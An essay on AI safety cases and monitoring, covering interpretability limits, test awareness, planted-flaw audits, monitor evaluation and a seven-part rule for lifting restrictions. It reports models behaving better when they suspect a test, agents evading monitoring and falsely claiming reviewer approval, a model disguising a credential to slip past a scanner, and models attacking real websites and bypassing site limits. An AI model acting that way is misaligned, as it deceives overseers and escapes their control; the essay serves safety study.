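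Incomplete coverage of a model's concepts seriously limits the evidence from its internal activity. Anthropic found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, Anthropic had found about 3%. Google DeepMind tried sparse autoencoders on a range of practical tasks, got mostly negative results, and moved most of its effort elsewhere.

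Newer work suggests that researchers may not always need autoencoders. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can describe a model's activity as sparsely with ordinary neurons as with autoencoder features. Amodei described most neurons in 2025 as an incoherent mix of words and concepts, but in November 2026 Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. That would make a neuron with several meanings much less confusing.

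Working directly with neurons also avoids the error an autoencoder adds when it rebuilds the activations. But we cannot infer from a clearer view of a model's parts how often someone inspecting them would recognise deception.

### Searching for a planted flaw

Anthropic ran a more direct test in 2025. One team deliberately gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to identify it. Several succeeded, and Amodei writes that some of them used interpretability tools productively.

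The advantage of such an experiment is that the organisers know the right answer. But the investigators also knew there was a flaw to find, which gave them reason to keep looking. The auditor of a new model has to decide when to stop without knowing whether there is one. An experiment with only flawed models also can't measure the false alarm rate. To measure it, the organisers would have to include sound models and count how often investigators reported flaws in them.

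Suppose an auditor thinks a model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and the audit finds 75% of flaws and wrongly flags 10% of sound models. A clean result lowers that chance to about 1.4%. If real flaws are harder to find than planted ones and the audit catches only 30% of them, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 3.9%.

### Does the model suspect a test?

Interpretability can add most to behavioural evidence when a model may be aware that it is being tested. Researchers look for a pattern of internal activity that grows stronger when the model recognises a test. They suppress the pattern, a technique known as steering, and run the test again. If the model now behaves worse, its earlier good behaviour may have depended on suspecting that it was being tested.

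*Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) discusses Anthropic's steering work on a Claude Sonnet model, in which simple steering was more effective than complex methods. Steering can disrupt a model in other ways, so worse behaviour after steering does not prove that the model was pretending. Suppressing an unrelated pattern of similar strength would be a useful comparison.

Developers now address test awareness when they assess their models. Anthropic's *2025 pilot risk report* includes a section on models' ability to reason subtly about evaluations and another on trials with models with planted problems. Before it released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic studied their internal activity as well as their behaviour. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon covers test awareness and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of chemical and biological risks.

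An easier method is to tell the model it is being tested and see whether its behaviour changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. A developer who saw only the 7% figure would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats without the line by a factor of almost five. The experiment was quick and used only one task. Fable 5.2 may also have suspected a test even without the line, so its true cheating rate in ordinary work could differ from both figures.

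The same post shows that a model's own account can be misleading. Fable 5.2's explanations sounded so honest that peralice at first thought the automated graders were wrong to accuse it of cheating. Closer inspection showed that the numbers the model claimed to use were slightly different from the ones in its code.

*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat during complex tasks. This is encouraging, but it would be much more encouraging with evidence that the models did not recognise the tests.

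A model's true rate of misbehaviour can be lower or higher than the rate measured in tests. Shah and Farquhar report that Gemini models sometimes behaved worse when they recognised a test, because they took it for a test of strategic skill. A comment on *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* says that recognising a test can make behaviour better or worse. Google DeepMind therefore builds some of its tests from real situations that its models have encountered in use. Shah and Farquhar expect these tests to catch early, clumsy attempts at sabotage but probably not very competent ones.

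### Planted examples and real cases

Developers need confirmed cases of deception to measure a detector, and they have few. So they create some, by instructing or training a model to deceive. How well the result carries over depends on how many real cases resemble the planted ones:

real detection rate = s × d₁ + (1 − s) × d₂

Here s is the share of real cases that resemble the planted examples, d₁ is the detection rate for those cases, and d₂ is the detection rate for the rest. If s is 60%, a detector that catches 95% of the cases that resemble the planted examples and 20% of the rest will catch 65% overall. Tests on planted examples can measure d₁ very precisely, but they can't measure s or d₂.

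Developers can also make a detector's measured accuracy out of date by training against what it finds. Suppose a model has 100 bad tendencies, a detector finds 90 of them, and the developer trains those 90 away. The detector now finds none of the ten that remain, though it found 90% before the training. This can happen even if nobody intends it and the model doesn't know about the detector. The developer can slow the process by using some detectors only for checks, but repeatedly choosing the model version that passes those checks will gradually have a similar effect.

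There are real examples of milder misbehaviour. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions of AI agents writing software. About 2% contained severe cases of evading monitoring, and about 2% contained severe cases of misrepresenting success. Some agents falsely claimed that a reviewer had approved their work.

Two percent of 8,600 is about 170 sessions, which is enough to estimate a new monitor's detection rate to within about five percentage points if that rate is near 90%. But the sample includes only sessions that somebody found, so it leaves out cases that left no recognisable trace.

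Comparing the cases found by two different monitors can show roughly how many both missed, much as ecologists estimate animal populations. Suppose a monitor of written reasoning finds 60 confirmed cases and a monitor of internal activity finds 50, with 30 cases in common. The first monitor found 30 of the second's 50 cases, or 60%. If it also found about 60% of all cases, the total would be about 100. Together the monitors found 80, so they would have missed about 20.

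The estimate is valid only if the monitors fail independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle cases, the true total is higher than the estimate, and their agreement is misleading, as it was with the two ultrasonic meters at the Byron nuclear plant. Monitors trained on the same planted examples are especially likely to miss the same cases.

### Amodei's case and Nanda's doubts

Amodei argued in April 2025 that people have to examine a model's internals to learn whether it is deceptive, since a deceptive model would also give reassuring answers when asked. He bet that within five to ten years, interpretability would reliably diagnose problems even in very advanced models, much as an MRI scan reveals disease. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei still thought it was too early for laws to require such scans, because it was unclear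 what a law should ask companies to do.

Nanda replied the next month in *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*. Nanda had once shared Amodei's view and still agreed that behavioural tests have deep flaws, but now thought interpretability's flaws were just as deep. The tools make errors, and researchers have no known correct answers to check them against, according to a summary of the essay by Nanda (2025). Proving that something is absent is also very hard. Even if researchers understand 99% of a model, the deception could be in the remaining 1%.

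One reader suggested running only the part of the model that researchers understand. Another objected that existing explanations accounted for at most about 20% to 50% of even the tiny parts they tried to explain. The suggestion would be more attractive if that share rose a lot, but a model cut down to the parts people understand might no longer be useful.

Nanda proposed combining imperfect safeguards, and valued interpretability mainly because its errors differ from those of other methods. Combining safeguards helps only to the extent that they don't miss the same problems.

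Nanda tentatively suggested that "highly reliable" means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. By the rule of three, a developer would need about 3,000 realistic attempts without a miss to demonstrate that rate. Nobody has 3,000 confirmed attempts by a deceptive AI, so even if a tool were that reliable, it would be very hard to prove.

Results since then mostly support Nanda's view. Simple classifiers and steering have been more useful than detailed maps of features, and Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for 80,000 Hours, reports that Nanda now considers the most ambitious version of mechanistic interpretability probably dead. Nanda had also called written reasoning an easier source of evidence, and OpenAI's measurements support this. But Google's training run shows how easily a developer can damage that evidence.

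Amodei can cite the findings on neurons in his support, as well as the work on test awareness, which answers a question that behaviour alone can't settle. The five to ten years he allowed have barely begun. But none of these results includes a detection rate for serious deception that nobody planted, so a scan that finds no deception is only modest evidence that a model is safe. A scan that does find deception is much more useful, because investigators can follow it up with other tests. So for now, interpretability gives developers better grounds for keeping or restoring a restriction than for lifting one.

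## What the cases have in common, and a rule for AI safety cases built from them

The table compares ten decisions about whether monitoring should replace an exclusion. Public authorities made eight of them, and AI companies made the other two.

| Case | What nobody could observe | What made it observable | Threshold | Who judged | What stayed forbidden | What would reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
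| Clozapine | Which patients were losing white blood cells | Regular blood counts | Benefits above risks, with no figure | FDA | Dispensing without a current count, until 2025 | New safety information, with no finding specified |
| Natalizumab | Who would develop the brain infection | Symptom checks and a registry, later an antibody test | Benefits above risks, with no figure | FDA | Use with other drugs that suppress the immune system | A judgement that risks exceed benefits |
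| Blood donation | HIV infections too recent for a test to detect | Tests for the virus's genetic material | No clear rise in risk, with no figure | FDA | Donation soon after certain sexual contacts or HIV-prevention drugs | A rise of unspecified size |
| Long flights on two engines | How likely the second engine was to fail | Worldwide counts of engine shutdowns | 0.05, 0.02 or 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | FAA | Flights beyond the approved diversion time | A high rate leads to an inquiry, then possibly to limits |
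| One pilot in cruise | Whether a lone pilot had become unfit to fly | Nothing as good as a second pilot | Safety equal to two pilots | EASA | The whole proposal | Not applicable, as the exclusion remains |
| Reactor power | True power to within 2% | Ultrasonic flow meters | Extra power limited by the meter's accuracy | NRC | Power above the analysed limit | A meter out of service for too long |
| Driverless vehicles | How safely the system drives alone | Test miles and incident reports | 50,000 miles per stage, or 500,000 for trucks | California DMV | Hazardous loads and large buses | Unsafe vehicles or withheld information |
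| AI prescribing | How often the system makes serious errors | Physicians' reviews | A number of reviews, with no maximum error rate | Utah's AI office and licensing division | Controlled substances and other drugs outside the agreed lists | No finding specified |
| Claude Fable 5 | Which users wanted help with attacks | Misuse classifiers | Several days of expert attack, disclosed on release day | Anthropic | Most help with hacking | No finding specified |
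| OpenAI's paused models | When a model was exceeding its permissions | Monitors of actions, reasoning and internal activity | None published | OpenAI | Live internet access in frontier training | An alert that staff can't rule out in time |

### What the cases share

All but one of these exclusions were lifted in whole or in part, but each time a narrower exclusion remained, at least at first. It usually covered whatever the instrument still missed, or whatever would do the most damage if the instrument failed. The FDA continued to exclude donors on HIV-prevention drugs, which can keep the test from detecting an infection. California allowed driverless trucks on its roads, but not driverless petrol tankers.

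The best evidence came from events that were common, easy to record and closely tied to the harm. White-cell counts fall before a patient on clozapine gets a dangerous infection, and shutdowns of one engine let regulators calculate how often both would fail. Regulators had more trouble where they had no such event to count. California has no formula for turning hard braking into a rate of injuries, and nobody has found a way to detect a pilot's collapse that is as dependable as having a colleague in the next seat.

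Most of the thresholds were vague. Only the FAA and the NRC tied permission to a measured result. California and Utah specified how much testing a company must do but not how well its system must perform. Clear conditions for withdrawing permission were also rare. In most cases, an official has to notice a problem and then decide whether it is bad enough to act on.

The meter at Byron was wrong, and Cruise's account of an accident left out part of what happened. A better threshold would not have prevented either failure, because the evidence was bad. A rule for lifting exclusions therefore has to cover the instrument and the people who report its readings as well as the activity.

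### Engines do not adapt to their monitors

An engine wears out the same way whether or not the airline tracks its oil consumption. But a blood donor can lie about recent sex, and a company can leave details out of an accident report. AI models may also adapt to monitoring, both during a task and through training.

During a task in OpenAI's tests of the long-running model it paused in 2026, a scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model disguised the credential until the scanner no longer recognised it. OpenAI concluded that such a model can learn an approval system's blind spots. Training can also make a model harder to monitor, without any plan on the model's part. In the training run that Google disclosed in October 2026, a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, and the model left more of its shortcuts unmentioned.

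An average detection rate is misleading when a model adapts to its monitor. Suppose a model can get past a restriction by 100 routes, and the monitor catches 99% of attempts on 99 of them but only 20% on the last. If the model chose routes at random, the monitor would catch about 98% of its attempts. If the model kept trying and then repeated whatever worked, it would settle on the weak route, where the monitor would catch only 20%. Engine failures have causes too, but they don't adapt to what mechanics overlook, so an average is less misleading for them.

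Standard safety engineering handles this poorly. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that engineers usually draw a boundary around the system and argue that its intended use is safe in the conditions they designed it for. They mostly leave out adversarial use, but with an AI model, the adversary could be inside the boundary.

So far there is more evidence that models can adapt to monitoring than that they routinely do. Anthropic studied the incidents in which its models attacked outside systems during cybersecurity tests in 2026, and found that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions. But the next model might behave differently, so a safety case should stop relying on a detection rate once a more capable model replaces the one it was measured on.

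### What OpenAI requires before training continues

On 28 September 2026, while its most capable models were paused, OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases in frontier training. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

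Under the guidelines, as the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 describes them, a safety case should cover how developers train the model to behave as intended, how they contain it and how they monitor it. The monitors should catch as much of every known kind of misbehaviour as possible, and developers should keep records that nobody can alter. If staff don't acknowledge a priority alert within a set time, training pauses automatically.

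Another member of the team then looks for flaws in the argument, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report. The training team has to respond. The reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run. If someone later finds a problem that could invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company must activate a plan to pause all affected training.

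A dissent report might well have helped at Byron, where the presentation to senior executives omitted the objections of four technical staff. The individual veto also helps, because one doubtful executive can stop a run that the others support. But everyone with a veto works for the company that wants the model. OpenAI plans to count safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for training, which helps only if the company rewards them for stopping a run.

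### Outside assessors at OpenAI

On 16 November OpenAI announced that staff from four organisations would work inside the company as assessors. Two of the four will examine the monitoring.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI. Apollo studies whether models try to subvert their developers' control. It will examine whether training rewards this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened while employees were using the models, and whether anyone reading a model's reasoning could detect it.

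*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests and monitors missed. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on another test of the monitors. Goodfire will use interpretability methods mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, a role Mowshowitz compares to contract work.

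The fourth assessor, the non-profit laboratory Transluce, will review how well OpenAI's alignment tests capture behaviour such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the terms of the six-week pilot in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment, and its staff will see safety case documents, raw chains of thought and many records of earlier training. They can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

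OpenAI can also ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report, and Transluce cannot publish results about models that only OpenAI uses. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full version. The publication limit matters a great deal for decisions to lift an exclusion, because the restrictions on training mostly concern unreleased models. The public most needs outside evidence about these models but will learn less about them than about released ones.

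In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access". NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes researchers who think the pilot falls far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal chat. Apollo's staff must involve OpenAI before having any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not approved in advance.

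OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and it expects to deepen the relationships. It has a reasonable case for protecting trade secrets. But the warnings at Byron came from engineers who disagreed with their managers, and an assessor who can talk only to approved employees is less likely to meet such people. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

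Before the pilot began, OpenAI had published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors. One principle gives the company time to fix a problem before the assessor publishes it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). This is sensible for a security flaw that outsiders could exploit, but the report should still include the original failure even if the company fixes it, because it is evidence about the instrument.

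### A safety case that outsiders took apart

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its Gemini 2.5 Pro model. Six reviewers from three organisations spent about four person-months on it. Google DeepMind had argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. To cause such harm, a model would need to understand its own situation and be as stealthy as a highly skilled person, and tests suggested that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

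The reviewers praised the clear structure but challenged the premise about stealth. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital released faulty software and lost more than $460 million after 45 minutes of unintended orders. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers. Both failures required only access to an important system and a breakdown of ordinary controls. A model with such access could presumably do similar damage without hiding anything.

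Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" either, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition, such as losses above $1 billion. The safety case covered use inside the company but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the safety case to decide anything.

The reviewers also asked how long the argument would remain valid. Models are more useful when they understand their situation better, so developers want to improve this ability, and ordinary progress will eventually undermine a safety case that depends on models lacking it. The reviewers therefore recommended that a safety case specify what observed behaviour would invalidate it, which amounts to a reversal condition.

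### Does anyone say when a restriction ends?

Feakins, Habli and Morgan of the University of York, whose definition of a safety case appears above, argue that most AI safety cases defend a decision to release a finished model, largely by pointing out that testers found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of choices engineers made throughout its design, and tests are only part of the argument for its safety. The researchers want a safety case to cover a system from its design until its retirement. Otherwise it can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps a decision.

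They also object to turning the arguments in safety cases into fixed standards, because a safety case should change as the system and its surroundings change. That is a fair objection to setting one number for the whole industry, but a company can still set a number for a particular permission before it sees the test results.

None of these documents sets a measured result that would end a restriction. OpenAI's guidelines, as 华尔街见闻 describes them, have much clearer conditions for stopping training than for lifting a standing ban such as the one on live internet access. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* came closer. It forbids releasing highly capable models until safeguards have "sufficiently minimized" the risk, but the word "sufficiently" leaves the whole decision open.

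More recently, OpenAI proposed limits on AI capabilities that all developers would share and that would change as confidence in safety grows. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would assess how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI has not said what a model must do to pass.

The law does not fill this gap yet. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI, run its own evaluations and request corrections. But Martino Lena argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, and that nothing compels them to disclose these choices. Lena proposes a public classification that would make the choices visible without dictating them. A condition for ending a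 restriction would fit well in that classification.

### A rule in seven parts

A company or regulator that wants to replace an exclusion with monitoring should put seven things in the safety case.

1. The fact that nobody could observe and that justified the exclusion.
2. The instrument that now reveals this fact, and how much time it leaves to act.
3. A threshold for the remaining risk, set before the tests begin.
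4. A test of the instrument by people who did not build it, using a method that does not share its errors.
5. A first step small enough that a mistake would do limited damage.
6. A finding that brings the exclusion back, and the person who must act on it.
7. A date for reviewing the decision, whichever way it went.

Naming the fact prevents a company from answering a question other than the one that led to the ban. Anthropic's hacking filter, for example, reveals much more about users' intentions than about the model's. The time to act matters because an accurate detector can still be too late, as when a scan finds the brain infection linked to natalizumab after it has destroyed tissue.

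The threshold has to come before the results because people can describe almost any result as reassuring once they have it. Doctronic's 97% agreement rate sounds high, but Utah never specified what rate would have been too low. If a company later finds its threshold unreasonable, it can change the number and collect new results.

Both the tester and the test method need to be independent. Exelon learned that its main-pipe meter was wrong only by using a method that did not rely on sound. A classifier that reads a model's internal activity might similarly be checked against a log of every request that leaves the company's network.

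The review date should apply to exclusions that a developer keeps as well as to those it lifts. World trade law lets a country keep a provisional ban only while it looks for the missing information. Likewise, a developer that keeps an exclusion should have to report what it has done since the last review to find out whether the exclusion is still necessary.

### Anthropic's suspension of live internet access

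In October 2026 Anthropic imposed the kind of restriction that this rule could eventually end. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by Claude models:

- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token
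- using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages

Some of the websites belonged to American federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal effect on the real world and were much less serious than the attacks it had disclosed over the summer. It cut off live web access for its internal evaluations anyway (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

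The summer attacks happened partly because a misunderstanding with a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation. When it later edited one record to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 still attacked, even though it acknowledged a greater chance of real harm. Correcting what models are told is therefore not enough, and Anthropic would also need a way to stop the models.

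The unobservable fact is whether a model with live access is about to seriously harm an outside system or person. Anthropic already has part of the instrument for detecting this. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a real-time classifier that flags a model that aggressively probes or tries to escape its test environment, or that unexpectedly gets internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

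That is fast enough to prevent harm, but the classifier would have to recognise more kinds of behaviour. Unexpected internet access is a useful alarm only while access is forbidden. Once a model is allowed to browse, filing a false report on a government form can look much like ordinary web use.

The safety case also has to define what counts as a session. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, Anthropic found four incidents in 481 million transcripts, or about one per 120 million. Dividing the same four incidents by the 141,000 cybersecurity transcripts that Anthropic reviewed in July gives a rate of about 28 per million. The comparison is rough because Anthropic disclosed the incidents at different times, but it shows how a company could meet almost any threshold by counting sessions in which nothing could have gone wrong. In this example,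 a session counts only if the model has live access and a task that gives it a reason to use the web.

### Testing the classifier, with invented numbers

All the limits and test results in the rest of this example are invented. Suppose Anthropic sets a tolerance of one unstopped serious action per million sessions. A serious action is one that breaks into an outside system, damages or steals data, or gives an official body false information. The rate depends on two things that Anthropic can test separately:

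unstopped serious actions per session = attempts per session × share of attempts missed

Anthropic first runs 10,000 sessions against copies of real websites and sees no serious attempts. By the rule of three, the model makes at most 3 serious attempts per 10,000 sessions, at 95% confidence. Outside testers then plant 100 serious actions in other sessions, and the classifier catches them all, so by the same rule it misses at most 3%.

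0.0003 × 0.03 = 0.000009, or 9 per million

The safety case fails, even though nothing went wrong in any test. For it to pass, Anthropic needs more evidence about the model, the classifier or both.

| Sessions without an attempt | Planted actions, all caught | Upper limit per million sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 9 | Fails |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.9 | Passes |
| 100,000 | 100 | 0.9 | Passes |

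Multiplying the two limits is cautious, because both rates are unlikely to be at their limits at once. If the model makes attempts at rate p per session and the classifier misses a share q of them, the chance of a clean record in n sessions and m planted tests is about e^−(np + mq). For a given product pq, this chance is at most e^−2√(nmpq), which falls to 5% when pq is about 2.24/(nm). With 10,000 sessions, this limits missed attempts to 2.2 per million sessions after 100 planted tests and 0.22 per million after 1,000. The safety case still fails with 100 tests and passes with 1,000.

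If the classifier missed even one of the 1,000 planted actions, the upper limit on its miss rate would rise from 0.3% to about 0.47%, and the simple calculation would give 1.4 per million. Anthropic should decide before the test what it will do in that case. If it repeats the test until it gets a clean run, a bad classifier will eventually pass by luck.

The larger weakness is the assumption that planted actions resemble real ones. Suppose 90% of real attempts resemble the planted ones, and the classifier misses half of the unfamiliar 10%. Even if it misses only 0.3% of the familiar attempts, it misses about 5.3% overall, and the limit rises to 16 per million. By the simple calculation, the safety case holds only if no more than about one attempt in 1,500 is unfamiliar.

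Anthropic therefore could not rely only on tests built from the October cases. Outside testers should invent actions that the classifier's developers haven't seen, and report the results separately for each kind of action. They should also let a model try repeatedly to get past the classifier, since a model in real use might do the same. If the model finds a method that works most of the time, the average result over 1,000 tests no longer matters.

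The clean sessions have a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a copied website may behave better than it would on a real one. Planted tests don't depend on the model's good behaviour in this way, so adding more of them is probably a better use of effort.

### Reconnecting in steps

Suppose the safety case passes and Anthropic first allows 50,000 sessions in which models can read pages on an approved list of websites but can't log in or submit forms. A clean record would justify letting models read more websites, but it would provide little evidence about whether they can submit forms safely, so allowing that would need a separate step.

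Fifty thousand sessions are far too few to confirm the tolerance directly, which would take three million without a serious action getting through, but they are enough to reveal a rate far above it. If the true rate were one per million, the chance of any unstopped serious action in 50,000 sessions would be about 5%. One such action would therefore be good evidence that the rate is higher, so Anthropic should make it a reversal condition and cut access the same day.

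Blocked attempts provide an earlier warning. The calculation assumed at most 3 attempts per 10,000 sessions, or 15 in 50,000. If the classifier blocks more than 15 in 50,000 sessions, live access should stop even though nobody was hurt, because the assumption behind the permission has probably failed. Access should also stop when the classifier is out of service or when a more capable model replaces the one Anthropic tested.

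A low number of blocked attempts could also mean that the classifier is missing some attempts, so someone outside the team should compare its alerts with the network log every week. The permission ends after 90 days unless Anthropic renews it based on the new evidence.

### Pressure to loosen

Critics could object that a rule for lifting restrictions encourages companies to argue that they have met its conditions. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) makes this argument about proposals to halt AI development whenever outside auditors find a safety case unconvincing. Nobody knows how to prove that a dangerously capable model is safe, so Westover expects auditors to rely on unprincipled judgements. Given strong pressure to continue, companies would then carry on as before, "but now with a stamp of approval".

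Companies face this pressure with or without a rule. Anthropic released Fable 5 before the AI Security Institute had finished testing it, and no published threshold made that decision harder. A threshold set in advance at least lets outsiders see when a company has missed it. In the invented example, 100 perfect tests would impress the public, but the safety case would still fail.

Westover's concern remains serious wherever the result depends on judgement, as in the example, where someone has to judge whether planted actions resemble real ones. An assessor who relies on the company for access may hesitate to say they don't. The rule is therefore more trustworthy for a narrow permission, such as reading approved websites, than for a claim that a whole model is safe. It would also be more trustworthy if the assessor or a regulator had to agree to the threshold.

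### Harm that nobody can undo

Starting small and correcting mistakes works only if the first mistake is survivable. Westover compares planning to stop just before a model becomes dangerous to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. Even if the driver knows exactly where the edge is, the brakes may be slower than expected.

Slow reactions are a practical problem for AI monitoring. Knight Capital lost its money in 45 minutes, while OpenAI's August targets allowed up to an hour between detecting a problem and pausing the work. A safety case should therefore compare the time needed to stop the work with the time needed to do the harm. If stopping takes longer, the instrument should not count as monitoring.

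Under this rule, actions that risk the worst harms will usually stay forbidden. Suppose an unstopped action could help start an epidemic, and the developer will tolerate at most one per billion sessions. With 10,000 clean sessions, the monitor would also have to catch all of 900,000 planted tests resembling real attempts. Nobody could make that many realistic tests. The developer might still reduce the danger in other ways, such as removing the knowledge from the model, but it couldn't honestly claim that monitoring had made the permission safe.

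The rule also covers only the risk that the exclusion was meant to control. Westover points out that thieves could steal a model even if its developer never deploys it. A safety case for live internet access doesn't address theft, so it can't serve as general permission to continue development.

### Exclusions that never rested on observation

Some restrictions, such as the ban on experiments without consent, would remain even if monitoring were perfect. The first part of the rule should identify such cases early, so that the developer addresses the reason for the restriction instead of building a better detector.

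Many exclusions have more than one reason behind them, and Anthropic's suspension may be one of these. The people who run a government website never agreed to take part in tests of an AI model. They could reasonably object to a model submitting false forms and evading limits, even if the classifier stopped every serious case and the rest were harmless. Anthropic could answer that objection by testing on copies of their sites or by asking their permission, but not by improving the classifier.
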